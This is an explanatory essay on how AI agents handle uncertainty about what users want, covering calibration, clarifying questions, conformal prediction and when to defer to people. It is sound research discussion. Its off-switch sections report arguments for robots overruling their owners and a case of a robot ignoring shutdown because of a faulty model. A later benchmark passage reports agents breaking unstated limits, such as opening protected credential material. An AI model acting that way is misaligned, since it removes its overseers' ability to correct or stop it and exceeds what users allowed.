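To decide which cases to send to human review first, a system only has to rank them correctly. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that accuracy on the cases a system keeps stays the same if the scores change but their order doesn't. Deciding where to stop sending cases is harder. In an experiment on AI judges, which are models that evaluate other models' answers, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that one uncalibrated method gave 87% of cases a confidence of at least 90%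 but was right on only 77.7% of those cases. One remedy, used in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), is to measure the error rate at each possible cutoff on cases with known answers, allow a margin for sampling error, and pick the most permissive cutoff that meets the target. To use this method for intent, somebody first has to find out what users really wanted in those cases.

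Well-calibrated confidence can also be useless. A system that gave 78% confidence for every request in the table would have a calibration error of zero, but it wouldn't help the manager choose what to check. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), can be used to detect this problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) presents a method for predicting which of two answers a particular person will prefer. On PRISM, a collection of people's judgments of chatbot answers, the method cut the calibration error from 8.4 points to 2.7. But the Brier score only improved from 0.240 to 0.224, and giving 50% confidence every time would score 0.25. The method's confidence was accurate on average, but it was still little help in deciding which predictions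 to trust.

### Asking agents for two numbers

In June 2026, Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried to separate doubt about the goal from doubt about the next step. An agent shopping for a shirt might report low confidence because the store has many similar shirts or because the user never gave a size. Matsnev therefore prompted agents for two numbers at every step:

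- **Action confidence** is the agent's estimate, from 0 to 1, that its chosen action will bring it closer to completing the task as it understands it.
- **Request uncertainty** is 0 if the request settles everything, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing.

Before choosing an action, the agent had to estimate how uncertain the request was and ask for clarification if the estimate was 0.5 or higher. It could still see its earlier estimates and explanations.

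The tests used WebShop, a simulated online store, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Matsnev made half the tasks underspecified by deleting details such as a product's color, or by making instructions vague, as in "put a mug somewhere". Five models attempted 100 tasks with each method in each setting. With the two comparison methods, the agent gave a single confidence score, and one method kept past scores in the agent's history. Agents using these methods could also ask for clarification.

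Matsnev scored the agents by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged requests that were incomplete) with recall (the share of incomplete requests that the agent flagged). The table below shows the averages over the five models, and its last row shows what an agent would score by flagging everything.

| Method | F1, shopping | F1, household |
|---|---|---|
| One score, not kept | 0.18 | 0.39 |
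| One score, kept in history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Two scores | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Flag every request | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Splitting the uncertainty into two scores clearly helped on the household tasks, improving F1 by 73% over the first method and 36% over the second. But F1 was still barely higher than it would be if the agents flagged every request, and in the store it was much lower. F1 doesn't count complete requests that the agents correctly left unflagged, so accuracy is a fairer comparison. With two scores, the agents classified 68% of household requests correctly but only 49% of shopping requests, about the same as tossing a coin.

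The average hides large differences between models. In the store, GLM-4.7 flagged 83% of the incomplete requests, and 69% of its flags were right. GPT-5.1 flagged about 10% of them, and 27% of its flags were right. The scores also meant different things from different models. When Matsnev raised the cutoff for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, GPT-5.1's recall fell from 48% to 4%, while the F1 of DeepSeek-v3.2-exp rose from 0.72 to 0.88. Anyone who wanted to rely on such a number would have to calibrate it again for each model. (Newer models may do better, and real requests are vague in less tidy ways than ones with words deleted.)

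The extra question slightly lowered average task success across all five benchmarks in the study, from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with two scores. Matsnev attributes this to agents reasoning about whether the request was complete instead of about the task.

The agents also estimated their own ability poorly. GPT-5.1's action confidence exceeded its success rate on every benchmark, with calibration errors of 24 to 66 points. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at 22% of their tasks. An agent like that could be right about what its user wanted and still badly misjudge whether it had done it.

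### Misreadings that look certain

A developer can give a model the same request several times and check whether the results agree, instead of asking it how confident it is. This works when the model wavers between interpretations, but a model can also misread a request the same way every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 on programming tasks with information removed. The models sometimes settled on a single wrong interpretation and gave no sign that the description was incomplete. If a model has a strong prior that "sales" means orders booked, ten runs will produce ten matching reports whether or not this manager meant that.

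*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found the same problem with questions. Measured uncertainty was lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the models answered incorrectly, whether the measure was based on agreement or on the probabilities a model gives to its own words. Asking models to state their confidence worked better with some of them, which suggests that those models can recognize an incomplete question even when their answers don't show it.

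*Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) studied models that turn network operators' instructions into configurations. Disagreement between samples was a reliable way to rank translations by risk, but confidence scores based on it were poorly calibrated because they missed errors that the model made consistently. Where the model was unsure in the output also hinted at the cause. Uncertainty about a parameter suggested that the operator had left out a value, while uncertainty about a keyword suggested that the model had misread the instruction.

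*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models on sorting requests by intent. The calibration error was 6.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 76.8 points for SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, the worst of the group. These figures are based on word probabilities, not stated confidence, and choosing from a fixed list of intents is much easier than working out what someone wants from a report. But they show that a developer can't assume a model is well calibrated without measuring it.

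A more direct approach is to look for other interpretations before answering. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) has a model generate possible clarifications of a request, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely they spread. This could expose an ambiguity even if the model would always choose the same interpretation when answering. The method still depends on the model generating the interpretation the user meant.

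An accurate estimate of uncertainty does little good if the agent ignores it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) found in experiments that fabricated evidence about things nobody could know shifted agents' stated probabilities by 3 points but their decisions by 48.

Uncertainty can also get lost during a long job. *LProp* (2026) describes how an agent may pass a tentative judgment to its next step without the doubt, and then treat it as settled. A user also can't find the chance of overall success by multiplying the confidence scores for each step. Lin and colleagues prove this with an agent that takes two steps, both of which succeed only if a coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step, and multiplying gives 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the scores are still perfectly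 calibrated, but the true chance is zero. Intent errors tend to be linked across steps, since an agent that starts with the wrong meaning of "sales" will get every later chart wrong too.

### Keeping every option that might be right

A statistical method called conformal prediction can turn unreliable confidence scores into a limit on the error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model. The language models used in the paper are long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on which model is used.

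Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. A language model proposes four possible actions, the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. The robot then has to decide which options it can rule out.

To set the rule, the researchers first collect 400 example situations and label the right option in each. They score each example as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right option, then sort the scores from smallest to largest. For an accepted error rate of ε, they take the score in position 401 × (1 − ε), rounded up, as the value q. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option to which the model assigns a probability of at least 1 − q. If only one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

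For an error rate of 15%, q is the 341st score. If that score happened to be 0.8, the robot would keep every option with a probability of at least 20%. An office agent with the same cutoff would go ahead with the sales report if it put "payments" at 91% and "orders" at 9%, but would ask if they were at 70% and 30%. (Ren and colleagues actually make the cutoff a little stricter, to allow for an unlucky set of examples.)

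The probabilities don't have to be calibrated. If the model often gives the right option a low probability, q will be high, so the robot will keep more options and ask for help more often. When GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the last options on the list, replaced Google's PaLM 2, the planner still met its target of 85%, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the model could see. With a target of 75%, the robot chose the right plan in 76% of trials when it could ask for help, compared with 41% when it never asked. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. The guarantee therefore covers the robot and the person together, and a robot can meet it even if it asks for help in nearly every trial. The guarantee also covers only the choice of plan. In an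 office kitchen, another robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in 76%, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

The guarantee weakens when users or tasks change because it assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the examples. Suppose a system is right for 90% of requests from most users but only 40% from a minority who make a tenth of the requests. Its overall success rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%, so it meets a target of 85% even though it fails the minority 60% of the time. At a firm where those users make half the requests, the same system's success rate would drop to 65%.

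Agents add a difficulty because what an agent encounters at one step depends on what it did before. Ren and colleagues deal with this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, but future sequences must still resemble the examples. They suggest that a household robot could collect examples from its own user, who would say what they really meant. Labeling 400 examples took the researchers one and a half to four hours, and a user whose job or habits changed would need to provide new examples. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers the robot's questions correctly.

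### What it is worth to let a person decide

Conformal prediction limits how often a system is wrong, but it treats all errors alike. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes the stakes into account. A robot is considering an action without knowing its value to a human, U. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The paper analyzes when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working, but the same calculation applies to an agent deciding whether to ask for approval.

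A rational human who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] on average, where E stands for the expected value given the robot's beliefs. Without the human, the best the robot can do is act if the expected value is positive and do nothing otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from letting the human decide is the difference:

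gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative. It is greater than zero whenever the robot thinks that the action might help and might also do harm.

Suppose an action is worth +10 if the robot has understood what the human wants and −50 if it hasn't.

| Chance of a misunderstanding | Value of acting alone | Value of letting the human decide | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 5 |
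| 1% | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4 | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 | 0.5 |

If asking costs 1, the robot should ask in the first case and act alone in the second. With these stakes, it should ask whenever the chance of a misunderstanding is above 2%. This is the earlier cost rule for review with a perfect reviewer, but here the robot applies it to itself.

The calculation supports part of the forecast, because a system that really has cut its misunderstandings to 1% is right to stop asking. But the robot can only use its own estimate of the risk. If it puts the chance at 1% when it is really 10%, it will act alone and earn 4 on average. Asking would have earned 9 − 1 = 8, so its overconfidence leaves the human 4 worse off per decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

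A robot that knows a person's preferences exactly can still benefit from deferring to that person, who may know something about the world that the robot doesn't. For example, a sales manager might have just heard that a client has gone bankrupt. An agent that knew everything about the manager's wishes but hadn't heard the news would still send that client a report.

### When the human or the model is wrong

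In the game's first version, the human always decides correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax this assumption with the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Even an adult's occasional mistakes can make deferring the worse choice. If the human in the numerical example makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring at a 10% risk is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 50 = 7.6, which is still better than the 4 from acting alone. At a 1% risk, deferring is worth 8.86, less than the 9.4 from acting alone, so asking would do harm even if it took no time or effort. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes.

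*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) develops this objection for a robot that learns what its owner wants from a series of orders. The paper proves that if the owner sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model of the owner is correct, the ideal robot does better by acting on the preferences it has inferred than by obeying every order. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for its owner. This is a serious argument for eventually letting a system overrule its user.

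The argument depends on the model including everything the owner cares about. When Milli and colleagues left some of those things out of the robot's model in simulations, the robot obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. If an assistant's model of what the sales manager cares about leaves out refunds, the assistant will treat an instruction to subtract them as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features to the robot's model did much less harm. The robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

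Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model of the owner's preferences is incomplete. The robot obeys for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their experiment, and checks whether it would have chosen each action itself if that order were its only evidence. It should nearly always agree, because almost any sensible order fits some set of preferences. If it often disagrees, its model probably lacks something the owner cares about, and it should keep obeying. The test works for a robot that adopts whichever preferences make the orders most likely, but the researchers don't know of an equally simple test for the ideal robot.

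Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much harm wrong starting assumptions can cause. In one of his games, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 or +54. Both values are greater than 1, so a robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. In 5% of games, the robot has the error and the risky action is harmful. The resulting loss averages 2.5 across all games, more than the 2 that the human can gain at best.

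An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot still expects to do better by continuing. More instructions don't help either, because the error keeps the robot's beliefs from converging on the truth. Carey's games are tiny and show only that this failure is possible, but a mistaken prior could cause the same failure as a wrong sign does.

If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can get an average of 0.9 from the game, as long as the robot can't avoid the switch. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on one small, verified component rather than on the robot's whole model of what people want. A comparable safeguard for an office agent would be a rule in its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and permissions. The rule would require a person's approval for every payment above a certain amount, however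 confident the model is.

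## Asking the user before acting

An agent that is unsure what its user wants can act on its best guess, ask, or wait until it learns more. Ren and colleagues' robots asked whenever more than one option passed the cutoff, however busy the person was. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) uses two probability thresholds to account for the burden a question puts on the user.

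### Acting, asking and waiting

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an assistant that ran inside Microsoft's email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate how likely the user was to want to schedule something in response. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was in the middle range, LookOut asked the user first. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

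To find out where "low" ends and "high" begins, the designer has to put a value on each result. Suppose the sales manager tells an agent to "get the third-quarter report ready for clients". The agent finishes the report but doesn't know whether the manager wants it sent now. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results might be worth this much to the manager:

| Agent's choice | Manager wants it sent | Manager doesn't want it sent |
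|---|---|---|
| Send | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If p is the probability that the manager wants the report sent, the expected values are

send: p

ask: 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.2p

wait: 0.4p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.4p.

The agent should wait if p is below about 17%, send if p is above 87.5%, and ask the user if p is in between. This assumes that the agent's estimate of p is well calibrated.

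The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the manager is negotiating and an interruption does 0.1 more harm than usual, asking is best only between 33% and 75%. The agent will then leave more wanted reports unsent and send more unwanted ones. Horvitz gives other examples. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the agent should be surer before it acts. Failing to act does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so the agent can be less sure.

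LookOut could also do part of a task. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. The agent with the sales report could save the email as a draft. The manager could then send it with one click, and the draft would do no harm if the manager wanted to wait.

### Choosing what to ask

Some questions are much more useful than others. Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

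H = −Σ P(g) × log₂ P(g),

where the sum runs over the goals the user might have. Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 bit when two goals are equally likely. The expected gain from a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer).

Suppose the agent has no clues about this manager and starts from the earlier figures, a 70% chance that "sales" means orders booked and a 30% chance that it means payments received. The entropy of this distribution is 0.88 bits. The agent is considering three questions.

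| Question | Chance of "payments" after the answer | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Should I count orders or payments? | 0% or 100% | 0.88 bits |
| Is the report for the finance department? | 63% if yes, 10% if no | 0.24 bits |
| Would you like a chart for each region? | 30% either way | 0 bits |

The first question separates the two readings completely. The third doesn't separate them at all, because managers who want orders and managers who want payments are equally likely to want charts. (The figures for the second question assume that 80% of managers who want payments would say yes, compared with 20% of those who want orders.)

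Information gain doesn't measure how much a mistake would matter. If the agent also thought the manager equally likely to want the charts or not, it would gain a full bit about them from the third question, which is more than it gains about "sales" from the first. An agent that maximized information gain would therefore ask about the charts first, even though a missing chart is only a nuisance and the wrong sales figures could lose a client. It should instead give priority to the doubts where a wrong guess would do the most harm, as Horvitz's calculation does.

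### Recognizing an ambiguity and answering anyway

A model may be able to recognize that a question is ambiguous but still answer it without asking what the user meant. Su and Cardie tested this in *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026) with 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. They had ten models answer the questions as usual, and used another model to check whether each response contained a clarifying question, meaning one that asks the user what they want. Separately, they asked the same models to judge whether each question was ambiguous.

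| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
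| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% |

Nine of the ten models recognized more than half of the ambiguous questions, but none asked for clarification on even 5% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models detect the ambiguity but don't show it. The models may be worse at detecting it than this implies. Qwen2.5-14B could hardly tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, and GPT-4.1 also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous (third column). If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have annoyed many people whose questions were clear.

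Answering may also be reasonable here. A wrong answer about a film wastes a few seconds of the user's time, so Horvitz's threshold for acting would be low. A response that named all three actresses would also count as an answer, so the figures don't measure how often a model picked one film without saying so.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made most of them even less likely to ask for clarification. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages made answers more accurate, but they can't show which film the user meant. This suggests that assistants with access to a user's files may find a plausible answer and use it without checking whether it is the right one.

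Su and Cardie attribute this behavior to training that rewards models for answers people rate as helpful. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, changing the rewards should change the behavior. All ten models were old by 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Training models to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer questions about financial tables. Before answering, the model can question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who knows the question's intended meaning. The method adds two rewards to the one for a correct final answer: one for asking useful questions and one for asking at the right time.

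To score usefulness, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply and once with the reply deleted. The reward is proportional to

ln P(correct answer | with reply) − ln P(correct answer | without reply).

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. The method multiplies this by 0.3, for a reward of about 0.42. A reply that only repeats the original question gets almost no reward. The researchers have to freeze the copy so that the scoring doesn't change as the model learns. When they let the model being trained score its own questions, its final results were much worse.

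The reward for timing depends on whether a person labeled the original question ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. It gets 0 for answering a clear question directly.

In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", but the table lists amounts for both 2018 and 2019. A model that had been prompted, but not trained, to ask questions requested "more context". The user repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong total of 131,028. The model trained to ask questions asked which period the user meant, learned that it was the end of 2019, and gave the correct figure of 73,260.

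Li and colleagues tested the method on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The score in the table measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only, no reinforcement learning | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
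| Reward for correct answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With reward for useful questions | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With reward for timing | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The model rarely asked questions when trained without the reward for timing, though the ones it asked were good. Without the reward for usefulness, it asked often but got less out of the replies. Even the full method produced many needless interruptions. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so the question was already clear about three-fifths of the times the trained model asked for clarification.

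In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (June 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues took a different approach, using a separate small model, the clarifier, to monitor another agent. Whenever the agent uses a tool, the clarifier receives the result and decides whether to ask the user a question. Its training reward is the increase in the probability it assigns to the user's true goal after the exchange. This approximates expected information gain, which would take far too long to calculate over every possible goal and reply. The reward for not asking is zero, so a distracting question can score lower than no question.

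The researchers also had to restrict the simulated user to giving details only when a question was specific and relevant. If the simulated user reveals everything in response to a vague question, the clarifier doesn't need to learn to ask specific ones.

Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on 500 retail customer-service tasks and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task, and average success fell slightly, to 23.0%. When they raised the limit on the trained clarifier's questions, success first rose and then leveled off or fell. They attribute the leveling off or decline to irrelevant conversation distracting the agent.

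The gain is modest partly because the agents also failed for reasons other than not knowing what the user wanted. Qwen3-8B, one of the five agents, succeeded in 15.4% of tasks with the vague request, 17.8% with the clarifier's help and 18.0% when the researchers told it everything the user wanted from the start. The clarifier's questions therefore helped this agent nearly as much as knowing the user's full intent did.

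### What agents do with incomplete instructions

CIGAsk and the clarifier are research systems. In October 2026, *AM-Bench* measured how often existing agents ask the user. It tested them on seven versions of each of 48 adapted tasks, such as transcribing audio, setting permissions on a shared folder and scheduling a meeting across time zones. One version gave the agent full information. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the limits on what the agent could do were ambiguous or missing.

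The study tested five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. Each ran in four harnesses: Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw. Three attempts per combination made 20,160 runs, with 2,880 for each version of the instructions. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and respected all the limits in the full version.

| Instructions | Completed | Respected limits | Succeeded | Asked the user | Estimated success with answers |
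|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

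The agents asked most often when they had no goal, but still in less than a third of runs. They asked much less when the goal was ambiguous, presumably because an agent with two possible goals can pick one and proceed. They asked least about limits. When the limits were missing, the agents respected them in only 4.7% of runs and completed the task in none of those runs.

The zero success rate overstates how badly the agents did, because the researchers scored them against rules they had never received. Some of the instructions encouraged agents to break those rules. In the meeting task, the full instructions prohibited the agent from opening a protected "validation packet" and warned that it contained credentials. The version with missing limits left out both and suggested using any validation material that seemed useful, so most human assistants would have opened the packet too.

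The version with ambiguous limits is a fairer test. In the same task, the instructions still prohibited retrieving clearly secret material, but described the packet as something used to complete the submission. Across all tasks with ambiguous limits, agents respected the real limits in just under half of runs and asked the user in 5.8%. Users do leave such rules unstated, so the result matters even if the agents were not entirely to blame.

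The harness affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents in three of the harnesses asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs, while those in NullClaw asked in 26.6%. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw but only 3.0% in OpenClaw, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%). How often a model asks therefore depends heavily on the product around it, and companies could change that rate without training a new model.

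Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how agents would have done with answers, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness on the same task with full information. If an agent asked and then failed, but had succeeded in two of its three runs with full information, its failure counted as two-thirds of a success. This method assumes that the user would have supplied everything that was missing, including things the agent hadn't asked about, and it ignores any limits the agent broke before asking. The estimates in the last column are therefore probably too high, and they are still far below the 76.5% that agents achieved with full information.

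The agents did get answers in *LHAW*, an earlier test by Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026). The researchers removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete versions. Agents could use a tool to question a simulated user, who knew the original task but revealed only the missing pieces. A model got credit for a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

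Researchers chose 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for using software tools, partly because Claude Opus 4.5 had solved them all. After they removed information from the instructions, it solved 47. When it could also ask questions, it solved 78, but it still failed 22 tasks that it could do with complete instructions.

These agents asked much more often than those in *AM-Bench*. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts on MCP-Atlas. One likely reason is that these agents had a tool for asking questions and someone to answer them, whereas Codex in *AM-Bench* ran in a non-interactive mode. But the models differed widely. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% without questions to 91% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and solved 79% of tasks with or without questions, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

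Pu and colleagues also tested whether a model would take the user's time into account. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. In 300 attempts, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. The questions raised its average score, which gave credit for partly finished tasks, by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. Each question to the executive therefore raised the score more on average, as one would expect if the model saved its interruptions for the most important missing information.

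### Whether questions can replace review

The best argument for relying on questions is that they take less of the manager's time than reviews. The manager might need a minute to say "payments, not orders" but half an hour to check a finished report. Suppose answering a question takes $1 of the manager's time, and the agent's error rates and the $20 cost of a review are the same as in the original example. If questions prevented 80% of the misreadings, the chance of failure would fall from 7.85% to 3.97%. A question would then be worth asking whenever an error would cost more than about $26, compared with a threshold of about $425 for a review.

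Good questions also make review less valuable. The larger the share of misunderstandings of the request they prevent, the fewer errors remain for the reviewer to find.

| Misreadings that questions prevent | Remaining chance of failure | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.85% | about $425 |
| 4.2% | 7.65% | about $436 |
| 37% | 6.06% | about $550 |
| 80% | 3.97% | about $840 |
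| All | 3% | about $1,111 |

*AM-Bench* estimates that when the goal was missing, 37% of fixable failures occurred in runs where the agent asked the user a question. When the limits were missing, the share was 4.2%. If those shares applied to the sales manager's agent, questions about the goal would make review unnecessary for some cheaper jobs. Questions about limits would change little, because the agent would seldom ask them.

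Questions also have to come early. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a long task. An answer about the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent was 10% of the way through, while an answer about which inputs to use stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, asking was worse than never asking. In 300 unscripted sessions, no leading model in the study asked at the best time, and the models ranged from asking too much to never asking.

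Even a well-timed question takes someone's attention. Asking first moves human effort from the end of the job to the beginning, which often saves time, but a manager who has to answer four questions before each report is still supervising the agent. The agent could ask fewer questions as it learns. LookOut recorded which messages led its user to schedule something and used this to improve its predictions. If the sales agent remembers that this manager counts payments, it needs to ask only once, at least until the manager wants something different.

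An agent may not use the user's answer properly. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in the exchanges between agents and the simulated user. It found that GPT-5.2 misinterpreted a response in 30% of the attempts in which it asked a question, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13%. The manager can say "payments" and still receive a report on orders, and may never find out unless someone or something checks the report.

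Gaps the agent doesn't notice are harder to handle. If it has never considered that "clients" might exclude former customers, it has no reason to ask about them. Horvitz's thresholds can't help, because the agent hasn't assigned any probability to the reading it missed. Lowering the threshold for asking would only produce more questions about doubts it already has. A reviewer who sees a former customer's name on the mailing list can spot the mistake without having thought of it beforehand.

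Finally, the user has to know the answer. Li and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and Pu and colleagues all used simulated users who had the complete goal or instructions. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that people in businesses may not know which details a complex task requires. A manager who has never thought about refunds may guess when asked about them, and the agent will treat the guess as an instruction.

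## Preferences people form only when they see the result

A manager with no view about refunds may form one only after seeing in a report how large they were. No file, past request or answer contains that preference beforehand, because it doesn't exist yet. Inference and clarifying questions can only uncover goals the user already has. If part of the goal forms when the user looks at the work, human review is still necessary.

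### Choices that depend on the question

Two decades of psychological research on decisions led to the view that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them, instead of reporting preferences they already hold (Slovic, 1995, *The construction of preference*).

The best-known evidence comes from experiments with bets, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic first published in 1971. Participants see two bets worth about the same on average, one with a good chance of a small prize (such as a 90% chance of $10) and the other with a small chance of a large prize (such as a 10% chance of $90). They say which bet they would rather play, and they also see each bet on its own and put a price on it. Many people choose the bet they will probably win but put a higher price on the long shot. A common explanation is that asking for a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

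An assistant that watched these people choose would conclude that they preferred the likely win, while one that asked them for prices would conclude the opposite, and neither would have misread the evidence. Slovic asks how anyone can define a preference, or in what sense it exists, if equivalent ways of asking produce different rankings.

People still have some settled preferences. The two bets are close in value, so a small influence can change which one people choose. But the sales manager wants the totals to add up both before and after seeing the report, and different wording won't change that. Preferences are more likely to form late when the options are unfamiliar or involve a trade-off, such as between a short report and a complete one.

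### Standards that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed something similar in people judging the output of language models, and called it criteria drift. They asked nine practitioners who had built products on language models to create automatic checks for a model's work. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen used their marks to choose among checks written by GPT-4.

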